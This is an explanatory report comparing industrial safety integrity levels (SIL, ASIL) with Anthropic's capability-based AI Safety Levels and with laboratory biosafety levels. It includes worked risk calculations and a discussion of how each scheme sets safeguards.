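# Safety integrity levels and capability-based safety levels for frontier AI models

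## What are the two kinds of safety level?

Safety levels are grades that people use to decide how much protection a hazardous technology needs. Two kinds matter for advanced artificial intelligence. An *integrity level* is a grade for how dependably a safeguard, such as a shut-off valve, a brake or a railway signal, has to work. Developers assign a *capability tier* to a model, the trained program at the core of an AI system, to state what it can do and what protection it therefore requires.

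Industry has used integrity levels for decades. The two main scales are the Safety Integrity Level (SIL) and the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). SIL runs from 1 to 4 and applies to electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in many sectors. ASIL runs from A to D and applies to road vehicles. Capability tiers are much newer. The main example in this report is the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Google DeepMind has a comparable scale of Critical Capability Levels.

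*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a critique of AI safety practice from researchers at the University of York, describes AI Safety Levels (ASLs) as a "potential analogue" of SILs. That is a fair description of their form, since a higher grade brings stricter requirements on both scales. But an engineer setting a SIL starts from a particular accident and asks how likely and how bad it would be, while a developer setting an ASL starts from the model's abilities, before anyone knows where most of its users will use it.

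### Hazards, risks and safety functions

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, gives the engineering terms exact meanings in its standard IEC 61508. The definitions of harm, hazard, risk and tolerable risk below come from part 4 of that standard, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010). An electric kettle can illustrate all four.

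*Harm* is physical injury, damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, such as a burnt hand or a scorched worktop. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm, such as a kettle's heating element. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. A kettle that spits hot water every other morning and one that might someday set fire to the kitchen both carry risk, but the first harm is more likely and the second is more severe. *Tolerable risk* is the risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Most households accept a kettle on the kitchen counter but would not accept one on the edge of a child's bath. Every SIL calculation needs a tolerable risk as its target, and measuring the kettle cannot determine what that target should be.

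A *safety function* is a specific action that keeps equipment safe, or brings it to safety, when a specific hazard arises. In the kettle, the safety function is cutting the current when the water has boiled away. A heat-proof handle also protects the user, but it is not a safety function because it takes no action when a hazard arises. IEC's introductory report *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2005) makes the same distinction for an electric motor. A sensor that switches off the motor before it overheats is part of functional safety, while insulation that withstands the heat is not, even though both may guard against the same hazard.

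The same report gives a fuller example that shows how the grade is set. A machine has a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator must lift to clean the blade. Lifting the cover cuts power to the motor and applies a brake. A hazard analysis might show that the brake must act before the cover has risen more than 5 mm, and that the blade must stop within one second. Those two figures describe the safety function. A separate risk assessment determines how certain the engineers must be that the blade will stop. This depends on whether a failure would bruise or amputate the operator's hand, and on whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

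That certainty is called *safety integrity*, and the SIL is its grade. IEC (2022), a slide overview of the standard, gives a specification much like the one for the blade. To keep a pressure vessel from rupturing, a valve should open in 2 seconds when the pressure rises to 2.6 bar, at SIL 2 and with a risk reduction of 150, meaning that ruptures should be 150 times rarer with this safety function than without it. The specification gives the vessel, the pressure, the time and the degree of dependability without naming a product.

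All of this assumes that somebody has specified the right action. According to the same slides, Britain's Health and Safety Executive studied 34 incidents involving control systems in chemical plants and machinery, and found that faulty specification was the primary cause in 44% of them, compared with 15% for design and implementation. The sample is small, but the finding is relevant to AI because listing what a safeguard must stop is harder for an AI model than for a blade.

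### Why there is no "SIL 3 model"

A SIL applies to a safety function, not to the equipment that performs it. According to IEC's note to the standard's definition, which the OPC Foundation, an industrial-data consortium, reproduces online, a SIL "is not a property of a system, subsystem, element or component". The term "SIL 3 safety-related system" means that the system is potentially capable of supporting safety functions up to SIL 3.

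Engineers often speak more loosely and apply a SIL to a single component. Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels* gives a typical phrase, "This PLC CPU is rated SIL3", about the processor of a programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that runs a machine. *What Is Meant By A SILn System, Subsystem Or Component?*, a help page on which the equipment maker Omron reprints IEC's guidance, explains that a subsystem's capability limits the highest SIL that anyone can claim for a function using it, but is not sufficient to achieve that level. If a SIL 3-capable controller is wired to a pressure sensor that sticks, the vessel does not have SIL 3 protection. The confusion has persisted, and IEC's draft third edition of the standard addresses it by separating more clearly the SIL that a function requires from the capability that a component has achieved.

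In *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Jens Braband of Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe of the testing company TÜV Rheinland asked whether AI needs a safety integrity level (SIL). They point out that the analyst who determines a SIL treats the control system as a black box. The required level depends on the consequences of failure and on what other protection exists, so it is the same whether the system contains relays, ordinary software or a neural network. They expect an autonomous driving system to need a SIL, as well as a nursing robot that gives medicine and carries patients. A driver-assistance system would normally not need one if a human can always override it. For speech recognition, they say the answer depends on how the result is used.

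Like speech recognition on that list, nearly everything a large language model does may or may not be safety-related, depending on how it is used. The same model may draft a birthday invitation and then help a technician interpret an alarm. The invitation needs no SIL, but interpreting the alarm might, because IEC's examples of safety-related systems include decision-support tools whose wrong results affect safety. "A SIL 3 model" therefore has no meaning under IEC 61508 until someone specifies the function, the hazard and the installation. Even if the phrase means a model capable of supporting functions up to SIL 3, it describes only a component, and someone would still have to engineer the rest of the chain.

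### What a capability tier grades

A *general-purpose model* is one that a developer trains without a single task in mind and that others then use for many. For example, people can use the same chatbot to translate a menu, plan a holiday and repair a spreadsheet formula. *Frontier models* are general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", in the definition that Feakins and colleagues adopt. A model loses this label once newer models are sufficiently more advanced, even though it still works exactly as before.

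A *capability threshold* is an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it, or may have it. In the same way, sensible parents lock up the bleach once they suspect their toddler can open cupboard doors. They do not first estimate how many times a year the child will go near the cupboard.

Anthropic (2023) built its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk, around this kind of trigger. By October 2024, the policy required the company to move up to the ASL-3 Security Standard, a set of measures against theft of the model, or the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, a set of measures against its misuse, when a model reached certain thresholds. One threshold that Anthropic added in March 2025 was the ability to give substantial help to a moderately resourced state programme developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Another was the ability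 to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Neither threshold refers to a particular installation or a tolerable frequency of accidents.

"An ASL-3 model" was ordinary usage, but "a SIL 3 model" is a mistake. Strictly, ASL-3 in the 2024 policy was the name of a set of safeguards, and "an ASL-3 model" was shorthand for a model that needed them. The shorthand did little harm because a model keeps its capabilities whichever customer uses it, whereas the need for a dependable shut-off valve depends on the pressure vessel it protects.

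Each kind of safety level leaves something out. Parents who know that their toddler can open doors know to fit a lock on the cupboard, but not how often the lock may fail to catch. Anthropic's outline of its planned ASL-3 deployment safeguards, published in October 2024, has the same gap. It describes four layers, including access controls and classifiers (programs that screen requests and answers as they pass), but sets no target failure rate for any of them. An integrity level would supply that rate, but it would not help anyone discover that a model had gained a new capability.

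The two kinds of level were also developed for different dangers. IEC's 2005 introduction, which accompanied the first edition of IEC 61508, expressly excludes precautions against unauthorised people who damage or interfere with a safety system. The engineers were concerned with worn relays, software errors and tired operators. Anthropic wrote its ASL-3 standards largely to guard against people trying to steal a model or use it to make weapons. Because these people deliberately look for weak points, a failure rate that holds for accidents may not hold for their attacks.

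### Two similar names and three origins

ASIL and ASL differ by one letter but are unrelated, so a grade on one scale can't be inferred from a grade on the other. ASIL stands for "automotive safety integrity level" and ASL for "AI safety level". Both could apply in the same car. The carmaker's engineers might assign ASIL D, the strictest grade, to a braking function, while the dashboard voice assistant runs on a model that its developer has placed under ASL-3.

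The integrity scales came first. According to IEC's 2022 overview, designers of safety systems in the 1970s worried mainly about hardware that wears out at random. IEC says it introduced SILs because complex systems brought more failures from wrong specifications and software errors. It published the first edition of IEC 61508 in 1998 and the second in 2010; the third should follow in early 2027, according to the 61508 Association's *What is IEC 61508?*. The car industry's adaptation is ISO 26262, from the International Organization for Standardization. Its part on hazard analysis appeared as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2011) and, in a second edition, as ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018). Anthropic's first policy took effect on 19 September 2023, with levels modelled on the biosafety levels of laboratories. Anthropic rewrote the policy comprehensively in February 2026, and by the end of May it had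 reached its eighth published version.

The two schemes also differ in who controls them. IEC 61508 provides a framework and example techniques for choosing a SIL, but it requires no particular method and leaves the choice for each function to those responsible for the plant. They cannot alter the scale itself, which a committee of national delegations agreed. Anthropic wrote the ASL scale, tests its own models against it and can revise it, as it has done repeatedly. The comparison below uses the ASLs as they stood before the 2026 rewrite.

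| | Integrity level (SIL, ASIL) | Capability tier (ASL) |
|---|---|---|
| Object graded | A safety function in a particular plant, machine or vehicle | A model, wherever people use it |
| Inputs | For a SIL, the risk without the function, other protection and the tolerable risk; for an ASIL, the severity of harm, exposure to the situation and its controllability | What the model can do, or may be able to do, compared with capability thresholds |
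| Output | How dependable the function must be, and how rigorously engineers must develop it | The set of security and deployment safeguards that the model needs |
| Number of levels | Four: SIL 1 to 4, or ASIL A to D | Numbered upwards from ASL-1, with no fixed top |
| Who assigns it | The organisations responsible for the plant or vehicle, under a published standard | The developer of the model, under its own policy |

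## How is an integrity level worked out for a known function?

To set an integrity level, an analyst estimates how often an accident would happen without the safeguard and decides how often people could tolerate it. The safeguard must then reduce the first rate to the second or lower. IEC 61508 expresses the required reduction as a SIL, often after a short calculation. For cars, ISO 26262 replaces most of the arithmetic with three ratings and a lookup table.

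### From the equipment to the gap

IEC 61508 divides the life of a safety system into 16 phases, from first concept to decommissioning, and the first five produce the SIL. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a teaching guide from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, describes these phases in order. The analyst first draws a boundary around the *equipment under control*, the machine or plant that could do harm. The boundary excludes the safety systems, because the analyst needs to know what the equipment would do without them. A whole ship is too large a unit because its systems and areas carry different risks, while a propeller alone is too small because some of its hazards come from how it interacts with the engine.

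The next step is to find the hazards. A common method in process plants is the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a workshop in which people who design, run and maintain the plant go through it section by section. They pair a property such as pressure or flow with a guideword such as "more", "none" or "reverse", and ask what could cause that deviation and what could result. For "more pressure" in a tank that separates gas from liquid, they might find that an outlet valve could close by mistake and cause an explosion. Safeguards can also create new hazards, which analysts may miss. Redmill (2000), in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*, gives the example of a fire system that goes off when there is no fire and releases its smothering agent into a room full of people.

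The analyst then estimates how often each hazardous event would occur and how bad it would be. Many companies keep standard values for these estimates, based on their own experience and judgement, and handbooks of failure data provide others.

Setting the tolerable frequency means accepting that some people will occasionally be hurt. According to Lundteigen, the offshore oil and gas industry often tolerates the loss of essentials such as escape routes or the control room no more than once in 10,000 years, and typically allows a single cause to produce such a loss no more than once in 100,000 years. British law also requires companies to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, not just to a fixed limit. Redmill points out that nobody knows what is practicable until the designers have compared options and costs, and by then the analyst has already set the SIL.

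The *risk reduction factor* is the estimated risk divided by the tolerable risk. If a tank would exceed its design pressure once in five years, and the company tolerates this once in 10,000 years, the factor is 2,000. The level a safety function needs depends partly on how the designers divide this reduction among safeguards. They can assign all of it to one function, which may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands and needs SIL 3. Or they can pair a function that fails at most once in 100 demands with a separate safeguard that fails at most once in 20, and the first function then needs only SIL 2.

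### A pressure vessel, worked through

Suppose a chemical plant has a vessel whose pressure rises dangerously once every ten years on average. A mechanical relief valve should open and vent the gas, but it fails 1 time in 100. The company tolerates two ruptures per million years of operation. It plans to add a *trip system*, in which a sensor detects the rising pressure and a controller shuts off the feed. How dependable must the trip system be?

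With the relief valve alone, the vessel would rupture 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years. That is 500 times too often. The trip system may therefore fail at most once in 500 demands:

required probability of failure = 0.000002 ÷ (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.002

This figure is the *average probability of failure on demand* (PFD), and 0.002 falls in the SIL 2 band. Engineers call the method *layers of protection analysis* (LOPA), because each safeguard is a layer that stops some of the accidents that got past the others.

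The required level depends on everything around the trip system, as the table shows. Each row changes one figure and keeps the others the same.

| Change to the example | Required PFD | Level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | SIL 2 |
| Pressure rises once in two years | 0.0004 | SIL 3 |
| Relief valve fails 1 time in 10 | 0.0002 | SIL 3 |
| No relief valve | 0.00002 | SIL 4 |
| Company tolerates 2 ruptures in 100,000 years | 0.02 | SIL 1 |

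Multiplying the probabilities is only valid if the layers fail independently. If the sensor and the relief valve share a pipe and sludge blocks it, both fail together, and the true rupture rate may be far higher than calculated. A real analysis must also add up the several causes of the same accident. In Lundteigen's worked case, the causes of a tank explosion together gave one explosion every 833 years, while the tolerable rate was one every 10,000 years. Adding a safety function with a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1, reduced the rate to one every 16,667 years. The method lets an analyst assume that the ordinary control system stops at most nine out of ten events, because a higher figure would treat it as a safety function, which it was not engineered to be.

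### Failures per demand and failures per hour

The trip system waits for years between emergencies, so the useful measure is how likely it is to fail when one occurs. IEC 61508 calls this *low-demand* operation, which covers functions that act no more than about once a year. Functions that act more often are in *high-demand* operation, and those that work all the time, such as a controller that holds a machine at a safe speed, are in *continuous* operation. For both, the standard uses the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour (PFH).

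| Level | Low demand: PFD | High demand or continuous: PFH |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

Each band includes its lower limit and excludes its upper one. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because, as Redmill explains, a year has roughly 10,000 hours. A SIL 4 function that faces one demand a year and fails at most once in 10,000 demands lets through at most one accident in 10,000 years, or about 10⁻⁸ an hour.

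The method for working out the level also differs. Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level Is Determined?*, which reprints IEC guidance, explains that in low demand the analyst needs both the demand rate and the tolerable rate of hazards, as in the pressure vessel. In high demand, the failure rate only has to be no higher than the tolerable hazard rate. If the operator of the rotating blade lifts its hinged cover many times a day, a failed brake will injure somebody almost at once, so the exact number of lifts no longer matters. A company that tolerates such an injury once in 1,000 years needs a PFH of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is SIL 2.

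### The risk graph

Many plants don't have good enough figures for this calculation. They can instead use a *risk graph*, one of the example methods in Part 5 of IEC 61508. It is a decision tree with four questions whose answers lead to a SIL.

- Consequence: would the accident cause a minor injury, serious permanent injury or one death, several deaths, or very many?
- Exposure: are people in the danger zone only some of the time, or frequently to permanently?
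- Avoidance: could they escape under certain conditions, or is escape almost impossible?
- Likelihood: without the safety system, is the chance of the event very slight, slight or relatively high?

The answers to the first three questions lead along the graph's branches to a row of results, and the fourth answer picks the result from that row. One row in the standard's example gives SIL 3 if the event is relatively likely, SIL 2 if the chance is slight and SIL 1 if it is very slight. Results across the graph range from no special safety requirement to a warning that a single electronic safety system is not enough.

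A workshop can complete a risk graph in minutes and doesn't need precise figures it may not have, such as a valve failing 1 time in 100. But the graph still depends on a judgment about tolerable risk. Whoever drew it decided, for instance, that one likely death requires a certain SIL, and a company that borrows the graph adopts that decision. The company therefore has to calibrate the graph against its own tolerable risk before using it. The same part of the IEC standard includes another qualitative method, a matrix based on the severity of the hazardous event.

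### How ISO 26262 grades a vehicle hazard

A carmaker has less control over the surroundings than a plant owner. The same steering fault can occur on a motorway or in a driveway, with a racing driver or a learner driving. The early guidelines published in 1994 by Britain's Motor Industry Software Reliability Association addressed this by rating faults only by how much control the occupants would have left. As Redmill describes it, the scale ran from 0 for "nuisance only" to 4 for "uncontrollable".

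ISO 26262 kept controllability and added the severity of the harm and the exposure to the situation. The analyst combines a malfunction with a driving situation, such as unwanted steering at motorway speed, and assigns the combination a class for each of the three inputs. The descriptions below paraphrase the standard's classes, and the frequencies and percentages come from its guidance on choosing a class.

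| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Most drivers meet the situation less than once a year | At least 99% of people involved can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe or life-threatening injuries, with survival probable | Most drivers meet it a few times a year | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | An average driver meets it once a month or more | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
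| 4 | (no such class) | It arises on almost every drive | (no such class) |

Each scale also has a class 0, for events that injure nobody, situations that are almost impossible, or faults that anyone can control. An event in any of these classes needs no ASIL.

The standard prints the result for all 36 combinations of the other classes, but you can also get it by adding the three class numbers. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything less gives QM, which means the carmaker's ordinary quality management is enough. Half of the 36 combinations give QM, and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, gives D.

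In electric power steering, for example, a fault could make the motor turn the wheels sharply without the driver's input while the car is travelling at speed on a main road. A resulting crash could kill someone (S3), almost every drive includes such roads (E4), and few drivers could correct the swerve in time (C3). These ratings add up to 10, so the requirement to prevent this fault gets ASIL D.

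The level falls if any one input is lowered while the others stay the same. If the engineers limit the motor's force so that at least 90% of drivers can hold the wheel against it, controllability becomes C2 and the level falls to C. If 99% can hold it, the level falls to B. If the fault could appear only while the car was towing a trailer, which most drivers do at most a few times a year, exposure would be E2 and the total would fall from 10 to 8, or ASIL B. If the crash would probably injure the occupants severely but not kill them, severity would be S2 and the level would be C.

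Exposure here refers to the driving situation, not the fault. A SIL calculation for a trip system uses how often the emergency arises and how often the other safeguards fail, while an ASIL requires neither these frequencies nor an explicit tolerable risk. The committee that wrote the standard set that risk implicitly for every carmaker when it filled in the table. The exposure class also does not depend on how many cars the company will sell.

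### What a level demands

To meet the level the analyst has set, the designers must satisfy IEC 61508's requirements for the hardware's reliability, its fault tolerance, and its development process.

The reliability demand is the PFD or PFH itself. For a simple device that gives no sign of having failed until somebody tests it, engineers approximate the PFD as half the yearly rate of dangerous failures multiplied by the years between tests. The half is there because a device that fails between tests will, on average, have been broken for half the interval by the next test. Suppose the pressure vessel's whole trip system fails in this hidden way once in 250 years, and technicians test it once a year. Its PFD is then 0.5 × 0.004 × 1 = 0.002, which only just meets the requirement. Testing twice a year would halve the PFD without new equipment. ISO 26262 also sets targets for random hardware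 failures that could violate a safety goal, at fewer than 10⁻⁸ an hour for ASIL D and 10⁻⁷ for ASIL B and C.

These calculations can make a design look safer than it is if the failure data understate how often devices fail. IEC 61508 guards against this by setting a minimum *hardware fault tolerance*, the number of dangerous faults that each part of the function must survive. The minimum depends on the SIL, on how well engineers understand the device, and on the share of its failures that are safe or quickly detected. Lundteigen applies the rule to a SIL 2 pressure trip. The transmitter is a complex device in which that share is 85%, so the designers must fit a second one. The controller is also complex, but its share is 95%, so one is enough. One valve is also enough, even with a share of 62%, because it is a simple device that fails in well-known ways.

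The standard also allows designers to justify a simpler arrangement with records of equipment in use. There is no agreed amount of operating experience needed for this. The certification company Exida suggests 30 million operating hours across at least ten applications, which Lundteigen works out as 3.4 years of operation for 1,000 devices. A software upgrade can invalidate the records.

Fault tolerance and a low rate of wear do little to protect against design mistakes. If a programmer enters the wrong pressure limit, two identical controllers will both fail to respond to the same emergency. Engineers call this a *systematic* fault, as opposed to a *random* one such as a worn spring. The standard addresses systematic faults by prescribing ways of working, graded by SIL. For hardware, developers must document each step at every level, but the documentation has to be far more effective at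 catching faults at SIL 4 than at SIL 1. The standard neither recommends nor discourages mathematical proof of the design at SIL 1, and lists it as one of several options from SIL 2 upwards. Developers who leave out a "highly recommended" technique have to explain why. Braband and Schäbe note that the software tables mark the use of artificial intelligence to correct faults as "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4.

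The work continues after the plant starts up, possibly for 30 years. The plant's owner has to record failures, recalculate the PFD from them, and test more often or replace equipment if the function no longer meets its level.

### Do the prescribed techniques produce the failure rate?

The weakest part of the scheme is the link between those techniques and the failure rates in the SIL bands. Engineers can use past failures to predict how often hardware will wear out. Software does not wear out, and testing can't confirm the lowest failure rates in any practical time, so the standard tells developers of a SIL 3 function to use SIL 3 techniques. It is unclear whether software written this way fails as rarely as SIL 3 requires.

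Redmill called the choice of techniques for each level the result of "value judgements", and argued that even perfect adherence to them does not necessarily achieve the SIL. He warned against concluding that a system is SIL 3 because the company followed the SIL 3 process. McDermid (2001), in *Software Safety*, looked for evidence that risk varies with the level of rigour. Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, quote his conclusion that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates, though he did not regard his assessment as conclusive. The European railway software standard EN 50128 prescribes the same measures for SIL 3 and SIL 4, although the two bands differ tenfold.

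Bishop (2005), in *SILs and Software*, tested the link on a real project. He used a theorem that he had published with Robin Bloomfield, which puts an upper limit on the failure rate of software. If a program contains N faults, and developers test it for T hours under realistic conditions and fix each fault when it first causes a failure, then

failure rate ≤ N ÷ (2.718 × T)

For a program to meet the SIL 1 limit of 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour after 10,000 hours of testing, N can be no more than 0.27. Bishop interprets this fraction of a fault as a probability, so there must be at least a 73% chance that the program contains no dangerous faults. For SIL 4, the chance must be 99.97%.

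The project was a new program of 200,000 lines that its developers wrote under a process that complied with SIL 1. They found about 800 faults, of which 25 were dangerous, and Bishop estimated that one or two dangerous faults remained when operational testing began. After 1,060 hours of final testing, the theorem guaranteed only 1,440 to 2,880 hours between dangerous failures, while SIL 1 requires at least 100,000. The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. This is reassuring, but the period is far too short to show that the equipment had reached SIL 1. The installation was still safe enough, because it had other protection in case the software failed.

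This is only one project, though Bishop says its data are fairly typical of SIL 1 work. It also shows a more general problem with the tables, which prescribe techniques by SIL and take no account of program length. The number of faults grows roughly with length, so the same process applied to 10,000 lines would probably have met the SIL 1 target. Ladkin (2005) reports that four specialists agreed that good practice leaves less than one defect per thousand lines of delivered code. Even at that rate, a million-line program could contain hundreds of defects.

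Defenders of the standard reply that it was never meant to provide what the critics say is missing. According to *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post on a system-safety mailing list, IEC 61508 deliberately attaches no probability to systematic failures. It rates a component's "systematic capability" from 1 to 4. The rating indicates how suitable the component is for functions up to a given SIL, and depends on the techniques its developers used. The writer thinks the general idea is "sort of right". The aircraft software standard DO-178B is more explicit that its levels should not be treated as failure rates. Bishop himself partly defends requiring more rigour at higher SILs. Each step up the scale requires ten times fewer dangerous faults, so it is reasonable to demand more work, even if nobody knows how much each technique contributes.

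This reply is fair, but it makes the probability much less useful. If the probability covers only random failures, the 0.002 for the pressure vessel accounts for sensors that stick and valves that jam, but does not account for a programming error that would make the trip system ignore every emergency. The company still needs the vessel to rupture no more than twice in a million years, whatever the cause.

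Another reply is that systems built to these rules have a good record. Short (2019), in *Does SIL Live up to Expectations?*, counted 710 million equipment-hours of service for train-control and signalling equipment designed to SIL 4, including some types that predate the standards but followed similar practice. He knew of no accident that such equipment had caused. Assuming one accident, a common way of handling a count of zero, gave a rate of about 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ accidents per equipment-hour.

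That looks like SIL 4 performance, but the SIL bands concern dangerous failures, most of which do not end in an accident. Short had almost no data on dangerous failures, so he borrowed a ratio from trains passing red signals in Britain, where about one in 500 potentially dangerous cases had led to an accident. On that basis the failure rate could be as high as 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ an hour, which is the SIL 2 band. When he added a guess at the equipment missing from his count, the rate improved to 10⁻⁸, at the edge of SIL 4. He considered the data insufficient for a firm conclusion. The record shows that these railway systems have been very safe, but the failure data are too thin to show whether the prescribed techniques made them so.

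Habli and colleagues suggest a way to narrow the gap while keeping the levels. They distinguish between how often something fails and how confident people can be that it works, and they argue that a good process increases confidence in its outputs, such as test results and proofs. Developers should then argue explicitly that those outputs support confidence in the particular safety function. For the pressure vessel, they would have to show why their tests and analysis give good reason to believe that this software will shut off the feed when the pressure rises, with stronger evidence for a higher SIL.

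## What did AI Safety Levels take from biosafety?

Anthropic modelled its AI Safety Levels on biosafety levels, the four grades of containment for laboratories that work with infectious agents. It borrowed the ideas that greater danger requires stronger protection and that the protection must be in place before work begins. But biosafety specialists choose a level by assessing the planned work as well as the organism, and Anthropic kept much less of that assessment.

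### The four biosafety levels

The US scale comes from *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, a manual published by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The first edition appeared in 1984 and the sixth in 2020. The table draws on *Summary of Changes to the Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2021) by ABSA International, an association of biosafety professionals, and on a North Dakota State University chart of the manual's fifth edition. A *biosafety cabinet* is a ventilated, enclosed workbench that keeps airborne droplets away from the person using it. An *autoclave* sterilises with steam.

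| Level | Kind of agent | Practices | Equipment | Facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSL-1 | Well-understood agents that do not consistently cause disease in healthy adults | Washing hands, no eating or drinking, decontaminating surfaces | Laboratory coats and gloves | Bench and sink |
| BSL-2 | Agents that cause human disease and pose a moderate risk | Limited access, an occupational health programme | Biosafety cabinet for work that may splash or create an aerosol | Autoclave available |
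| BSL-3 | Agents that may cause serious or lethal disease when people inhale them | Controlled access, opening live material only in a cabinet | Solid-front gowns, breathing protection as needed | Two self-closing doors in a row, air that flows inwards, hands-free sink |
| BSL-4 | Dangerous and exotic agents whose diseases are often fatal and have no vaccine or treatment | Changing clothes on entry, showering on exit, inspecting containment daily | Full-body suits with their own air supply | Airlocks, a sealed inner shell, separate ventilation |

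Each biosafety level adds to the requirements of the one below. BSL-4 also covers relatives of the deadliest agents when nobody yet knows how easily they spread.

Biosafety level criteria list what a laboratory must have and do, but not how often its containment may fail. A BSL-3 laboratory needs two self-closing doors and a yearly test of the facility, but the level sets no maximum number of escapes per century. IEC 61508, by contrast, sets target failure rates alongside its lists of prescribed techniques. Anthropic's outline of its ASL-3 deployment safeguards resembles the biosafety criteria in that it lists requirements without setting a maximum failure rate.

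### The organism and the work

Biosafety specialists grade the organism on a separate scale, the *risk group*, which runs from 1 to 4 and describes how dangerous an agent is to a healthy adult. Virginia Tech's *Risk Groups and Biosafety Levels* explains that the risk group alone does not determine the biosafety level, because somebody must also review the planned experiments. Lab Manager (2026), a trade publication, calls the level "the conclusion of a risk assessment". The same organism may need different levels depending on the procedure, volume and concentration.

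For example, people do rapid tests for the virus that causes COVID-19 outside laboratories, but scientists who isolate the live virus need much stricter precautions (World Health Organization, 2021).

WHO's *Laboratory biosafety manual, fourth edition* (2020) gives the example of a vial of blood containing Ebola virus, which poses no risk to laboratory staff until they come into contact with the blood. WHO therefore recommends a risk assessment in five steps. The staff gather information about the agent, the procedure, the building and the people involved. They judge how likely an exposure or escape is and how bad it would be, then plan controls, put them in place and review them. If they cannot reduce the risk to an acceptable level, they should consider not doing the work. WHO thinks staff competence probably affects the likelihood of an accident more than anything else.

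An engineer setting a safety integrity level (SIL) asks much the same questions about likelihood, severity and acceptable risk as someone using WHO's biosafety framework, although the framework relies more on judgement than on calculated frequencies.

Laboratories also divide the choice of biosafety level between people. Dartmouth (2024), a US university, requires the scientist in charge of a laboratory to assess the risk and suggest a level, but an institutional biosafety committee makes the final decision.

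### What Anthropic borrowed

In an October 2024 post, Anthropic described its levels as "Inspired by Biosafety Levels" and gave chess-playing bots as an example of ASL-1, comparable to the mostly harmless agents at BSL-1. A model's level depends on its abilities, much as an organism's risk group depends on its traits. Anthropic also restated a commitment from its first policy not to train or deploy a model without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Laboratories similarly set up containment before they receive dangerous organisms.

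A capability threshold resembles a risk group because it concerns the model itself, as a risk group concerns the biological agent. The ASL-3 Standards resemble a biosafety level because they are packages of protective measures. Biosafety specialists assess the planned work before choosing a biosafety level, but under Anthropic's 2024 policy, a model that reached the threshold had to meet the ASL-3 Standards whatever its users planned to do.

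AI Safety Levels also address different dangers from biosafety levels, which mainly protect laboratory workers and the public from accidental infection. The US biosafety manual covers theft and deliberate misuse in a separate chapter on *biosecurity*. According to ABSA International, the 2020 edition added material on vetting staff and on cybersecurity to that chapter. The ASL-3 standards deal largely with these biosecurity concerns, although the scale takes its form from biosafety.

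### Where the comparison breaks down

A laboratory tries to keep a pathogen inside, and at BSL-4 staff decontaminate all waste before it leaves. An AI developer, by contrast, usually trains a model for people outside the company to use.

The comparison still works for a model's *weights*, the learned numbers that make it up. A thief who copied them could run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer could not recall every copy, just as a laboratory could not recall an escaped virus. Several of the security measures Anthropic outlined in October 2024 are containment in this sense, including requiring more than one person to authorise access to the weights and planting fake weights to detect intruders.

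The biosafety analogy works less well for deployment. Customers send requests to Claude and receive answers while the weights stay on guarded servers, and Anthropic must decide which answers are safe to give. Laboratory containment measures such as airlocks and gowns do not help with that decision, so Anthropic had to design its classifiers without a precedent in the biosafety manual. A developer that publishes its weights gives up containment altogether.

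Laboratories also tend to know more in advance about what they are handling than AI developers do. In the US manual, specialists summarize known pathogens and recommend containment for particular activities. CDC and NIH's *Section VIII—Agent Summary Statements* describes these summaries as only a starting point for a laboratory's own assessment. A new model lacks even this starting point, so its developer has to look for its abilities after training has created them.

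A promise not to *train* a model without adequate safeguards therefore depends on predicting what the model will be able to do. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a "6x scaling buffer", a safety margin meant to give warning before larger models gained a dangerous ability. In October 2024 the company acknowledged that its techniques could not predict such a margin with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough estimates.

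Biologists also face unknowns. When samples arrive from an unexplained outbreak, WHO advises laboratories to treat them all as potentially infectious. A catalogue also doesn't help a laboratory that has misidentified its sample. The 2020 US manual added cases of workers who caught *Brucella* bacteria after laboratories mishandled or misclassified them. AI developers can follow WHO's rule by applying stricter safeguards until tests rule out a dangerous ability. A threshold that covers what a model "may" be able to do has this effect.

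The last difference is who sets and applies the scale. Anthropic does both for its own models. In the United States, public agencies publish the biosafety levels, and over 200 scientists and other professionals contributed to the 2020 manual. The manual is advisory, but CDC and NIH's *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories* (2009) notes that legislation has sometimes made compliance mandatory.

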